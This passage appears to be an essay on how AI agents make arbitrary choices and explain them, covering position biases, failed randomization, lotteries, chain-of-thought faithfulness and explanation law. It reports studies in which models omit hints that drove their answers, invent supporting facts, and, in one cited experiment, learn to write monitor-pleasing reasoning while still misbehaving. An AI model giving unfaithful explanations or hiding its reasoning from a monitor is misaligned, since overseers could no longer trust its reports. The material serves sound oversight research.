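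Training can create such a preference where none existed. Song and colleagues invented retailers and trained three small models to choose the better of two products. In one version, the better product carried a particular retailer's name 80% of the time. When the products were equally good, the trained models chose that retailer between 70% and 75% of the time. When the name went with the better product only half the time in training, no preference appeared. Training balanced in this way also removed most of the models' existing preference for Amazon.

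Instructions were less satisfactory. Telling models that a site had no connection with price changed little. Telling them that the disfavoured retailer was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points, but by giving them a new assumption that might be false. For an agent that shops for a user, hiding the site's name until the agent has compared the items seems a better first step. In the study, hiding the names weakened the preference but didn't remove it.

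### Asking a model to toss a coin

If a model has habits like these, its designer might instruct it to choose at random. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, tested this approach by telling models to answer "1" with a certain probability and "0" otherwise. When they asked for "1" 49% of the time, the models answered "0" nearly every time. When the requested share rose above 50%, they switched to "1". Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's word choices are, had almost no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

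The models behaved like a forecaster who believes there is a 49% chance of rain every day and so always predicts a dry day. Each answer is the best single guess, but the answers together don't have the right proportions. Models that gave several answers in one conversation did better on average, because they corrected for their earlier answers.

Newer models have the same trouble. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open models. In one game, two players each choose a letter, and one player does better if the letters match while the other does better if they differ. In the simplest version, matching on either letter earns the same prize, so the matching player has no basis for choosing between them. The three commercial models each chose whichever letter was listed first in 348 to 355 of 360 replies, even though they could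 reason before answering.

Foster had put each letter first in half of the trials, so the models' totals came out close to 50–50. Anyone who saw only the totals would have thought the models were choosing at random. An engineer who audits an agent's picks should therefore count them and also check whether they depend on the order of the options.

Foster also asked the models to carry out a lottery between two letters, with fixed chances from 1% to 99%. Without help, Haiku and Gemini chose the likelier letter every time the chances were unequal, and Luna chose the less likely one in only 6 of 960 replies. Foster then let the models request random numbers from an outside tool. Each should have chosen the less likely letter about 166 times in 960, and they did so 179, 178 and 168 times.

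The random-number tool did not make the models good at deciding which lottery to use. Foster raised the matching player's prize for one letter. The safe strategy for that player is still to play each letter half the time, because an opponent who wants a mismatch can anticipate a preference for the letter with the larger prize and play the other one. Gemini used the tool in every decision when the two prizes were equal, but in only 38% of decisions when one was four times the other, relying on its own reasoning in the rest. An opponent who had learned the models' habits could have gained about 4% to 14% against four of the six. Foster found no clear way to profit from the other two, Haiku and Luna.

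So the people who run an agent should decide when it draws lots and with what probabilities, and the agent should only carry out the result. Foster recommends something similar when the right probabilities are known. The water agent has no opponent in the game theorist's sense, but a chemical company that learned how the agent breaks ties could arrange to be listed first.

When models were shown their earlier choices and asked for an even split over ten decisions, five of the six usually switched letters from one decision to the next. Gemma 4 produced exactly five of each in all 48 sequences. Coin tosses would rarely split so evenly. Taking turns is better than tossing coins for sharing work among equally good suppliers, because it guarantees equal shares even over a short period. It is a poor method wherever someone could profit from knowing whose turn is next.

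### Why repetition changes the question

When an agent picks one of two equally good hotels for a traveller, the other hotel loses a booking but has no grounds for complaint. The other hotel may close, however, if a million travellers use the same agent and it picks the same hotel each time, even though no traveller had a reason to avoid the other one.

Yang and Zhang give an example in which each pick is reasonable but the total is wrong. A program must assign a fragment of genetic material that matches genes A and B equally well. Of the other fragments, 1,000 matched only A and 1,500 matched only B, so the program should assign such fragments to A 40% of the time to keep the proportions right. All five models they tested calculated this correctly, then nearly always answered B. If there were 500 such fragments, assigning them all to B would give it 2,000 of 3,000 fragments, or 67%, when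 its share should be 60%.

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman make the moral version of this point in "The Algorithmic Leviathan" (2022). They argue that an arbitrary decision usually doesn't wrong anyone merely by being arbitrary. An employer may prefer some applicants for a silly reason, but applicants generally have no right to a sensible decision, with exceptions such as discrimination. The moral problem appears when many employers use the same algorithm, or algorithms built from the same data, because the same person may then lose many opportunities for no good reason.

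Suppose 1,000 equally good applicants each apply to ten employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the employers choose independently and at random, about one applicant will be rejected by all ten. If the employers all use the same system, 500 will be, even though the employers send out 5,000 rejections in both cases and none of them treats any applicant worse than in the other case.

Buying from different AI companies may not prevent this. Song and colleagues found that models from different developers largely agreed about which websites to favour, and Blankenstein and colleagues found that five of their seven models tended to favour the same tools. Neither study measured whether any business lost customers as a result. That would also depend on how many people let agents choose for them.

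Accurate systems can still disagree, however. In 2020 the computer scientists Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun showed that models for predicting whether people will reoffend can be almost equally accurate overall and still give conflicting predictions about many individuals. If two models each misjudge 100 of 1,000 people, and they misjudge different people, they disagree about 200. The result for each of those 200 depends on which model the developer released. The developer may have had an excellent reason to release a model but no reason to prefer that one to the other, in which case the choice between them was itself a pick.

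### Drawing lots for scarce places

Creel and Hellman suggest adding randomness so that the same people don't lose every time. In a 2024 paper, Shomik Jain, Creel and Ashia Wilson argue more broadly that allocating scarce resources fairly with machine learning often requires some randomness. Several people may have a claim to a job, a loan or a hospital bed. A strict cut-off gives everything to the person just above the line and nothing to the person just below it, even if the system can't reliably tell them apart. A lottery gives both a chance, and it can be weighted towards people with stronger claims.

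Suppose a training scheme has 100 places and 300 applicants. The scores show that 40 applicants are clearly strong and 100 are clearly weak, while the other 160 are too close to separate. The scheme could admit the 40 and fill the remaining 60 places by lot from the 160, giving each a 37.5% chance.

One objection is that the lottery wastes information, because even a poor score may be slightly better than chance. Suppose the upper half of the 160 would complete the course 62% of the time and the lower half 58%. Taking the 60 highest scores would produce about 37 graduates, and the lottery would produce 36. Losing one graduate may be acceptable if it gives all 160 people a chance. Far fewer people would accept the lottery if the places were hospital beds and it meant losing one more life. Jain, Creel and Wilson's proposal is strongest where the scores are weak and the people near the cutoff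 have similar claims.

The loss can also be smaller than it looks to a single employer. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that when competing employers all adopt the same algorithm, they can make worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the method each would otherwise have used. Some variety in hiring methods can therefore benefit employers too.

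Another objection is that when two good models disagree about an applicant, a person should read the application again instead of drawing lots. This is right when a second reading is quick and likely to help, just as the water agent should buy a cheap and accurate test. If the reader can't separate the 160 either, a lottery is still needed.

A lottery for one scheme also doesn't create more places. The scheme still rejects 200 applicants, and the lottery changes only how it selects some of them. Someone who cares only about the number of rejections will see no point in it. The lottery is fairer to people with similar claims, and it makes the same people less likely to be rejected everywhere they apply, provided each scheme makes its own draw. If ten schemes reuse one set of random numbers, the same people will lose in all of them. A lottery doesn't help the 100 applicants whom every scheme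 considers clearly weak, though they may be in that group because of an error that all the systems share.

Sometimes everyone should make the same arbitrary choice. Drivers need to agree on a side of the road, and it would be disastrous if a hundred administrators each flipped a coin to choose one. Two water plants that feed the same pipes may likewise need to use compatible chemicals, even if nothing favours one chemical over another. In such cases the utility should pick once and have every agent follow that choice. But when its purchasing agents choose between equally good suppliers, uniformity doesn't benefit the firms they pass over, and separate draws or taking turns would give those firms a share of the work.

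## What explanation to ask of an AI agent

An agent that picked or drew lots has no first-order reason to give the engineer in the morning. If the utility insists on one, the agent can only invent it. An invented reason does more harm than admitting there was none, because the engineer may rely on it the next time the contaminant appears. The engineer needs a faithful explanation, which reports what produced the choice, whether or not it makes the choice look sensible.

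### Reasons that people invent

People readily explain choices they had no reason to make. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four pairs of stockings without telling them that the pairs were identical. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. When they explained their choices, people cited differences that did not exist, and nobody mentioned position.

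*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes this experiment and a later one in which Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces and then secretly swapped them. People noticed only 13% of the swaps. In the other cases, they gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had not made.

Wu repeated the trick with 50 people who were comparing answers written by an AI system, as people do when developers train language models. Each person chose the better of two answers and then explained the choice on another page. For four of each person's choices, that page showed the rejected answer in place of the chosen one. Participants noticed 9% of these swaps. One participant, comparing answers about why people call Lucifer the morning star, praised the answer they had rejected as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

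Some people who missed a swap gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen, so a mistaken explanation can still contain traces of the real one. But if people invent reasons this easily when they have nothing to hide and nothing depends on their answer, a rule that punishes "I had no reason" will lead to more invented reasons.

### Hints that models don't mention

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether that reasoning is faithful, researchers need to know what produced the answer, and one way is to introduce the cause themselves.

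In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, each pointing to a particular answer, and looked at the cases where a hint had influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the engineer shouldn't take a long explanation as a sign of openness.

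Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it from 39.7% of the time (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did. These percentages are rough, because three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates almost 13 percentage points apart.

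A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but in only 28.6% of their answers to the user. Young concludes that the models recognise the hint's influence and leave it out of their answers. A keyword match can't show that a model knew the hint had decided its answer, but the gap is large enough that the engineer should read the agent's reasoning as well as its summary.

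Critics argue that these tests make models look worse than they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider an option it had dismissed and find a good argument for it. That argument would then have helped produce the answer, even though the model didn't mention why it reconsidered the option. A model can also mention a hint that had no effect on its answer.

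This is a fair objection to treating the acknowledgement rate as a measure of honesty, but it is less reassuring for someone looking for a hidden motive. If the water agent's instructions favour the company that sells the treatment chemicals, the engineer needs to know that, even if the agent's argument for treatment is good and did influence it.

### Good arguments for contradictory answers

Models also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted anything. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?". The correct answer to one question in each pair is yes, and to the other no. The models answered each question ten times.

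Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is further south than a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is further south than the river, it often argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered no. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second. Either argument might persuade someone who saw only that one.

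Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. By this strict test, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, allowed a small amount of reasoning, on 0.04%. Rewording a question might also have changed which facts a model recalled, but in some cases the leaning was detectable in the models' internal activity before they began to reason.

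Low rates of unfaithfulness on geography questions don't guarantee low rates on the water decision. The geography questions had correct answers, so a model that reasoned well would usually reach them whichever way it leaned. When the evidence favours no option, good reasoning can't correct a leaning. The study also bears on whether an agent will admit ignorance when it should. With the small reasoning allowance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer some questions for lack of information. With an allowance about sixty times larger, it reasoned for longer and invented grounds for a yes or a no. Letting models answer "N/A" reduced unfaithfulness slightly for most of those tested but didn't eliminate it.

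### Answers that come before the reasoning

If a model settles on an answer before it writes any reasoning, the reasoning can't have produced that answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such answers inside five small models. They recorded each model's internal activity just before it began to reason, on 500 yes-or-no questions, and subtracted the average activity before a "no" from the average before a "yes". On 500 new questions, they measured how closely the activity matched this difference and used the result to predict the model's final answer.

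The score for the predictions was how often a question that the model went on to answer "yes" ranked above one that it answered "no". Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The scores were above 0.99 for every model on questions about whether a social interaction was acceptable, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles. Written reasoning also improved the models' accuracy most on the logic puzzles. The models seem to have worked out more of the logic answers as they wrote.

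The researchers then pushed the models' activity towards the opposite answer while they reasoned. Many answers changed, and the models often invented facts to support the new one. One model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible. After the push, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and judged the sentence plausible. This shows how a model can build an argument for a conclusion it reached some other way. However, the five models are much smaller than current agents, and a model trained for reasoning was hard to push in either direction. A model can also have good reasons for an early answer and then write them down accurately.

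How much a model relies on its written reasoning also depends on its training. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, by Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, found that on commonsense and analytical questions, models trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model relied heavily on their written reasoning. Ordinary chat models and other reasoning models often used theirs to justify an answer they already had.

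### When the options are close

The water agent's situation is closest to the stockings experiment, in which nothing favoured any option. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) describes a fairly similar experiment on models. Four models, each with and without extended reasoning, chose between pairs of drugs, public policies or software products and named the attribute that had mattered most. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high, and was better than its rival on at least one, so neither dominated.

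To check these statements, Freedman and Toni used each model's earlier choices to work out how much weight it gave each attribute. They multiplied each weight by the difference between the two options on that attribute and added the results. The table gives an invented example.

| Attribute | Weight | Drug A's lead over drug B, in levels | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
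| Safety | 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Adherence | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Durability | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The total of 3 favours drug A, and the formula that Freedman and Toni used would convert it to a 95% chance that the model chooses A. Safety contributes most to this choice, although efficacy has the largest weight. An explanation that cited efficacy would describe the model's general priorities accurately but be wrong about what decided this case.

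The calculation predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new pairs, but the models named the attribute that contributed most only 61% of the time. Agreement ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policies when it reasoned first. The models hardly ever named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, so their statements weren't random. Since the calculation mispredicted about a fifth of the choices, some mismatches may be errors in the calculation rather than in the models' reports.

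These results complicate the idea that an agent simply picks when no option dominates. The models' choices followed fairly stable weights, though nobody had told them which weights to use. If such an agent reported that it had no reason and chose at random, this would be as unfaithful as inventing a reason. To be accurate, it would have to report that it had applied weights that it couldn't fully describe and nobody had approved.

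Weak preferences also seem to make false explanations more likely. Wu asked 15 models to choose between two answers, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected the false claim, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Models were more likely to accept it when their original preference was weak, and one that accepted it then praised the answer it had just criticised. When Wu removed the models' earlier reasoning and left only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. An agent that the engineer questions in the morning may therefore be reconstructing its choice from whatever text remains. In a different kind of test, *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also found that unfaithful reasoning was more likely on questions where a model's initial belief was weak.

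The utility's engineers could run the stockings experiment on their own agent. They could offer it 200 choices between two suppliers selling the same treatment on identical terms, swap the order of the suppliers in half of the requests, and ask for an explanation each time. If the agent took the first supplier on the list 190 times and explained each time that the one it had chosen was more reliable, the engineers would know the explanation was false. They should include some pairs in which one supplier is slightly cheaper, to check that the agent hasn't learned to write "nothing favoured either" every time.

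### What written reasoning can still show

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for reasoning to count as a faithful explanation. The steps must have affected the answer, and the answer must depend on them. The reasoning must include every important cause. It must also follow the standards for reasoning of its kind, such as those of logic or the law. If reasoning fails to meet a condition, how much a reader can still learn from it depends on which condition it fails.

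Reasoning that hides the effect of a hint is misleading. Reasoning in which a model makes an error and corrects it later without saying so is more useful, because the final answer is still right. Reasoning can also be incomplete without being false. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

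Barez and colleagues accept that written reasoning can help people monitor a model even when it isn't a full explanation. If the water agent writes that it should treat the water because the chemical company will benefit, the engineer learns something important. The engineer learns much less from not finding such a statement, because the agent may have left it out. Monitoring is more dependable on tasks that are too hard for a model to do without writing out the steps. On an easy task, the model can reach its answer first and then write any explanation.

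The engineer can also check many statements in the reasoning without knowing whether they influenced the agent. If the agent writes that treating the water is better than blending it in both cases, the engineer can confirm this from the table. The table can't be used to check a statement such as "I chose treatment to protect children", because that statement is about the agent. The engineer should freely use statements that can be checked, but give little weight to the agent's statements about itself without further evidence.

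The engineer can get that evidence by changing one input at a time and checking whether the choice changes as the explanation implies. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes training models so that their self-descriptions match what they do, and these tests could supply the training signal.

Training can also make explanations worse. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, and the model learned to write such reasoning while continuing to misbehave. If the utility penalizes its agent for writing "no first-order reason", the agent's explanations may sound better without any change in how it chooses.

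### Would a human judge do better?

The utility may not avoid these problems by leaving such choices to people. Cox thinks that even an honest judge's opinion may not match how the judge decided. Such an opinion lacks what Cox calls an aligned explanation, in which the same reasons both describe how the judge reached the decision and justify it. According to Cox, a judge who is unsure what the law requires often can't rationally give one.

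In Cox's example, a security researcher named Turner sees a driverless car heading towards a crowd. Turner hacks the car and makes it swerve, and it hits a cyclist named Primo, who sues. Judge Hugh Mann is equally confident in two legal theories. Under the first, Primo must win, because nobody may use another person's body merely as a means to save others. Under the second, Turner must win, because acting to save the public is a complete defence. Under each theory, the opposite ruling would be an obvious and serious mistake. Having no more reason to rule one way than the other, Judge Mann rationally flips a coin, and Turner wins. The judge must then decide whether to mention the coin in the written opinion.

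| Ruling | If the first theory is right | If the second theory is right |
|---|---|---|
| For Primo | Right | Obviously wrong |
| For Turner | Obviously wrong | Right |
| For Turner, with the coin toss in the opinion | Obviously wrong | Obviously wrong |

The last ruling, which discloses the coin flip, is wrong on both theories, because both hold that the case has a clear answer and should not be decided by a coin flip. The same ruling without the disclosure dominates it, so a rational judge leaves the coin flip out of the published reasons, which then differ from the reasons that produced the decision.

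Cox expects the objection that perfectly balanced cases are rare, and replies that the problem also arises with unequal confidence and more sophisticated methods. Suppose the judge broke the tie by asking which party could better afford the loss. Giving that reason in the opinion would imply that you may use people's bodies if they have good health insurance, which is incompatible with the first theory.

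The argument works if an opinion has to serve two purposes at once, but this seems avoidable. The disclosure in Cox's example states that the case is "actually hard", which both theories deny. The judge could instead write, "I could not tell which theory is correct", which both theories can accept because it describes the judge. Cox could answer that a judge's confusion is not a legal ground for a ruling and would distort the law if it appeared as one. But the judge could disclose it in a separate note, where it wouldn't serve as a ground for the ruling. The real reason for silence may instead be that the losing party would be furious.

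The argument also doesn't apply to the water agent. A judge's opinion is part of the ruling, and later judges may follow it, whereas a record of how the agent chose is separate from the treatment. Treating the water yields 50 whether or not the agent discloses a draw, so disclosure doesn't turn a good option into a dominated one.

Cox's argument still counts against automatically preferring human judges, but Barez and colleagues give three reasons to ask more of models than of people. Investigators can often check what people in critical jobs say against documents and other evidence, whereas people often use a model's reasoning without checking it this way. Training can separate a model's real thoughts from its stated ones, even by accident, and people don't normally undergo training that does this. Engineers may also inspect the inside of a model, while nobody may inspect a person's thoughts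 at will.

The first reason could change, since an agent that logs every action may leave better evidence than a busy official. The second seems the strongest, and it gives the utility a reason to rely on something other than the agent's account of itself. The third is still partly a hope, because Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the most detailed inspection methods scale poorly to large models.

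### What the law asks for

Laws in Europe and the United States already give some people a right to an explanation. In the earlier example, a training scheme admitted 40 strong applicants and drew lots among the 160 it couldn't separate. Someone who lost the draw asks why and is told, "Nothing separated the applicants and we drew lots."

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to a significant decision made solely by automated means can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because, according to an automated credit assessment, she couldn't afford it. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used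 to turn her data into that result.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. Sending a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, the company must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

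This standard suits an honest lottery because it requires the scheme to describe the procedure it actually used. An invented reason would fail it. But the scheme's one-sentence answer covers only the last step. The applicant would also need to know what data the scheme used, why she was in the group of 160 and what would have put her among the 40. The scheme could then add that each of the 160 had a 37.5% chance and that nothing in their data affected the draw. If their scores differed slightly, it should write that the differences were too small to rely on, rather than that "nothing separated the applicants".

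Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a related right to people seriously affected by certain high-risk AI systems, including those that decide admission to education or training. The organisation using the system must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The fuller answer about the lottery would probably meet this requirement too, if the scheme added that the AI system had scored the applications and a separate program had made the draw.

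It is less clear whether people can use Article 86 yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2027. In the European Commission's original proposal, the delay covered the rules that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them, but not Article 86, which is in another chapter and was due to apply from August 2026. Under that wording, the right is formally in force, but an organisation could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the definition applies.

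American law is more specific about credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender needn't explain why a factor counted against the applicant.

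Suppose a lender has money for 50 cheap loans, but 80 applicants qualify equally, so it draws lots. A notice citing "insufficient income" would be false and would break the rule. In an accurate notice, the lender would explain that 80 people qualified, it could fund only 50, and a random draw decided among them. This seems specific enough, but Regulation B wasn't written with lotteries in mind, so the lender couldn't be certain that a regulator would accept it. The sample notice lists common reasons such as income and credit history, and a hurried lender might tick one of them, but the draw belongs in the space for other reasons.

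None of these laws gives the water utility's customers a right to an explanation. The GDPR right concerns decisions based on personal data, and Regulation B concerns credit. Article 86 excludes AI systems used as safety components in the supply of water. The utility therefore has to decide what its agent should record.

### A record for the water case

Suppose the utility's board decided last year that its agent should use a pessimism weight of 0.6 whenever it meets an unstudied contaminant and the evidence leaves several options admissible. A useful record of the night's decision might look like this.

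| Entry | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Options removed | Blending (40 if harmful, 45 if harmless), because treating yields 50 in both cases |
| Options left | Treating, partial treatment and waiting, each of which is best at some probability of harm from 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Evidence sought | A second sample, which gave the same reading; a message to the engineer on call, with no reply |
| Why the search stopped | The choice was due at 11 p.m., and the laboratory could not report before 8 a.m. |
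| Unexplained verdicts | The agent's classifier indicated "harmful"; not used, because it has no record of accuracy on new contaminants |
| Rule used | Pessimism weight of 0.6, which scores treating at 50, partial treatment at 48 and waiting at 40 |
| Who authorised it | The board, in its policy on unstudied contaminants |
| What would reopen the choice | The laboratory's result, evidence that leaves only one option admissible, or a correction that raises partial treatment's score by more than 2 points |

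If the board had authorised a lottery, the entry for the rule would list the options, the chance of each and the number drawn. For example, if the board allowed a draw between treating and partial treatment, the record might show that each had an even chance and that the draw selected treating.

If the agent had to give a first-order reason, it might write, "Full treatment was the responsible choice because the readings resembled those of known toxic compounds, and public health comes first." This explanation is shorter and more reassuring than the record, but nobody had established that the readings resembled anything toxic, and no rule of the utility put public health ahead of every other consideration. If the agent had waited, it could just as easily have written that waiting was responsible because nothing showed the contaminant to be harmful and unnecessary chemicals carry their own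 risks.

The invented explanation can cause trouble later. Another engineer may conclude from it that the plant has identified the contaminant as toxic, and the board may think the experts have settled their disagreement. A customer who objects to the cost of treatment will argue about sensor readings, although the board's weight of 0.6 decided the matter. From the record, the customer can see this and ask the board to defend the weight or change it.

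The utility could give its customers a short explanation: "We could not tell whether the substance was harmful. Our board had decided in advance to lean towards caution in such cases, so we treated the water. We will review this when the laboratory reports." Claiming knowledge it didn't have might reassure anxious customers more, but the utility would then find it hard to explain a laboratory result that contradicted the claim.

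The engineers' program should save each entry in the record as it removes an option, applies the rule or makes a draw, rather than leave the agent to compose the record from memory in the morning. It should store the record where the agent can't edit it. The entries about samples and messages should link to the logs of the instruments and the messaging system. If the program makes the choice and the agent only carries it out, the engineer can rerun the program on the same inputs and check that it selects treating. Young describes a similar method, in which a model translates a question into computer code. Because running the code produces the answer, the code is a faithful account of that step.

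The inputs can still be unfaithful. An agent that wanted to treat the water could enter 20 instead of 30 for partial treatment in the "harmful" column. The program would then score partial treatment at 42, and treating would appear to win comfortably. So each number in the table also needs a source, such as a cost estimate from the plant's accounts or the name of the expert who supplied it. The record should mark the agent's own estimates as such, and the engineers should check how far each one could change before the program selected a different option.

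## Judging whether a choice was arbitrary

Someone who later reads the water agent's record has to decide whether its choice was acceptable. American judges often have to decide the same thing about federal agencies' choices, and Vermeule wants them to change how they do it.

### The American test

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies make decisions, requires courts to set aside any that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". The Supreme Court explained these words in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Regulators had ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic seatbelts, but later cancelled the order because most carmakers planned to use belts that passengers could easily detach. The Court held that the cancellation was arbitrary, partly because the regulators had never considered requiring airbags alone.

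Under *State Farm*, an agency's decision is normally arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or gave one too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of opinion. In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, a case about the census, the Supreme Court (2019) repeated that judges should look only for a satisfactory explanation, with "a rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", and should not ask what they would have decided themselves.

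An engineer could apply the same list to the water agent. The agent would fail if it treated the water to please the company that sells the chemicals, never considered partial treatment, or claimed that the readings resembled those of known poisons when they didn't. The agent is harder to judge if it has done none of these things but the facts in its record don't support treating the water any more than waiting.

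Vermeule argues that such a choice should pass if it rests on valid second-order reasons. He and the legal scholar Jacob Gersen develop the idea in *Thin Rationality Review* (2016), arguing that there is still a rational connection between the facts and the need for a decision. On their reading, an agency acts arbitrarily only if it has no reasons of any kind, and the immigration board in *Judulang* would still lose under that test.

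This change is smaller than it may seem, because *State Farm* does not list a lack of first-order reasons as a failing. An agency that admits it couldn't tell which option was better hasn't contradicted the evidence or ignored part of the problem. The obstacle is the word "satisfactory", since many judges would not find that admission satisfactory.

### When other people react to the choice

Vermeule thinks one court reached the right result in such a case, the dispute over the laboratory for dangerous pathogens at Lawrence Livermore. *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (Judge Smith, 2012) describes how the Department assessed the danger. The Department's first study had left out the possibility of a terrorist attack, and an earlier ruling had required the Department to consider it.

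The Department started from an army model of an accident. In the model, a centrifuge spins six badly sealed tubes of the bacterium that causes Q fever and releases almost 10 billion airborne bacteria into a building with a single air filter, which stops 95% of them. The army concluded that the public was extremely unlikely to be exposed. The Department reasoned that its own laboratory would be safer, because the air passed through two sets of filters, each at least 99.97% effective, and the nearest public area was half a mile away. It then argued that a bomb or a plane crash would release no more than the accident in the model, because the laboratory held only small quantities and a fire would kill many of the pathogens.

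The opponents' objection that this model did not fit an attack had some merit, since good filters help little once a bomb has opened the wall. The Department had no such model for theft by an employee. It relied on the facts that fewer than ten people would have access, that all of them would be screened, and that the pathogens were in small frozen vials.

The court upheld the Department's analysis. According to ELR's summary of the ruling, *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012), the court accepted the Department's treatment of direct attacks, theft by outsiders and theft by employees. Smith wrote that when experts disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own experts, even if a court would find the others more persuasive.

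Vermeule thinks the Department faced what he calls strategic uncertainty, a deeper problem than a dispute between experts, because terrorists can read court opinions too. If they learn that the Department considers an attack unlikely, they may conclude that it is unprepared and choose Livermore. If they learn that an attack would release very little, they may choose another target. The Department's choice of model could therefore raise or lower the danger it was trying to measure, and nobody could tell which.

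That is a good explanation of why the question was hard, but the court didn't rely on it, and Vermeule admits to embellishing the opinion. The Department also had first-order reasons to build. It had been sending this research to other laboratories, which was expensive and risked contaminating or spoiling samples in transit. The Secretary had to rule on the lizards, but the court mentioned no law that required a laboratory at Livermore. The case therefore gives more support to trusting an agency's experts than to accepting a choice with no first-order reason behind it.

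Experience may not settle such a dispute either. The national laboratory at Livermore (LLNL) says the facility opened in February 2009, three years before the ruling. Three years without an attack would give a judge little evidence about which experts were right, because attacks are rare whether or not a building is well protected.

Other judges have been less patient with uncertainty about how people will react. In 2011 the D.C. Circuit struck down an SEC rule that would have helped shareholders nominate company directors, partly because the SEC had not chosen between competing estimates of the rule's effects or even guessed at them. The Secretary, by contrast, lost the lizard case after making what Noonan called a guess. In reply to the D.C. Circuit, Gersen and Vermeule argue that nobody could have predicted the SEC rule's effects, because they depended on how firms, investors and competitors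 would respond to one another.

### Settling for good enough

Gersen and Vermeule make the wider claim that a rational agency need not compare every option. Comparing options takes time and money, and an agency that insisted on finding the best possible rule might never adopt one. An agency may instead satisfice, which means choosing an option that is good enough.

The Supreme Court accepted something close to this in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), after the Federal Communications Commission adopted a stricter policy on swearing in broadcasts. The Commission had to give good reasons for the new policy, but it didn't have to prove that they were better than the reasons for the old one. It also had to explain any change in its view of the facts and take account of people who had relied on the old policy.

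Gersen and Vermeule accept a limit to this. An agency that already knows one option is cheaper and achieves more can't rationally choose the other. In the water case, the agent's own table shows that treating dominates blending, so the agent can't justify blending as good enough on the grounds that it never yields less than 40. The agent may still have a good excuse for not looking for a fifth option.

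Some of Gersen and Vermeule's other examples don't involve arbitrary choice at all. Suppose one policy is expected to save 10,000 lives, give or take 9,000, and another to save 9,999, give or take one. They rightly think an agency may choose the second policy despite its slightly lower average. But the agency then has a first-order reason for its choice, the far greater certainty of the result, which even a judge who rejected Vermeule's thesis could accept.

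Gersen and Vermeule also argue that the Supreme Court is already lenient in practice. They found 64 cases, from the *State Farm* term onward, in which the Court ruled on whether an agency had acted arbitrarily. Agencies lost five of these on that ground alone and another three partly on that ground. One study found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) won nearly 80% of such challenges in federal appeals courts.

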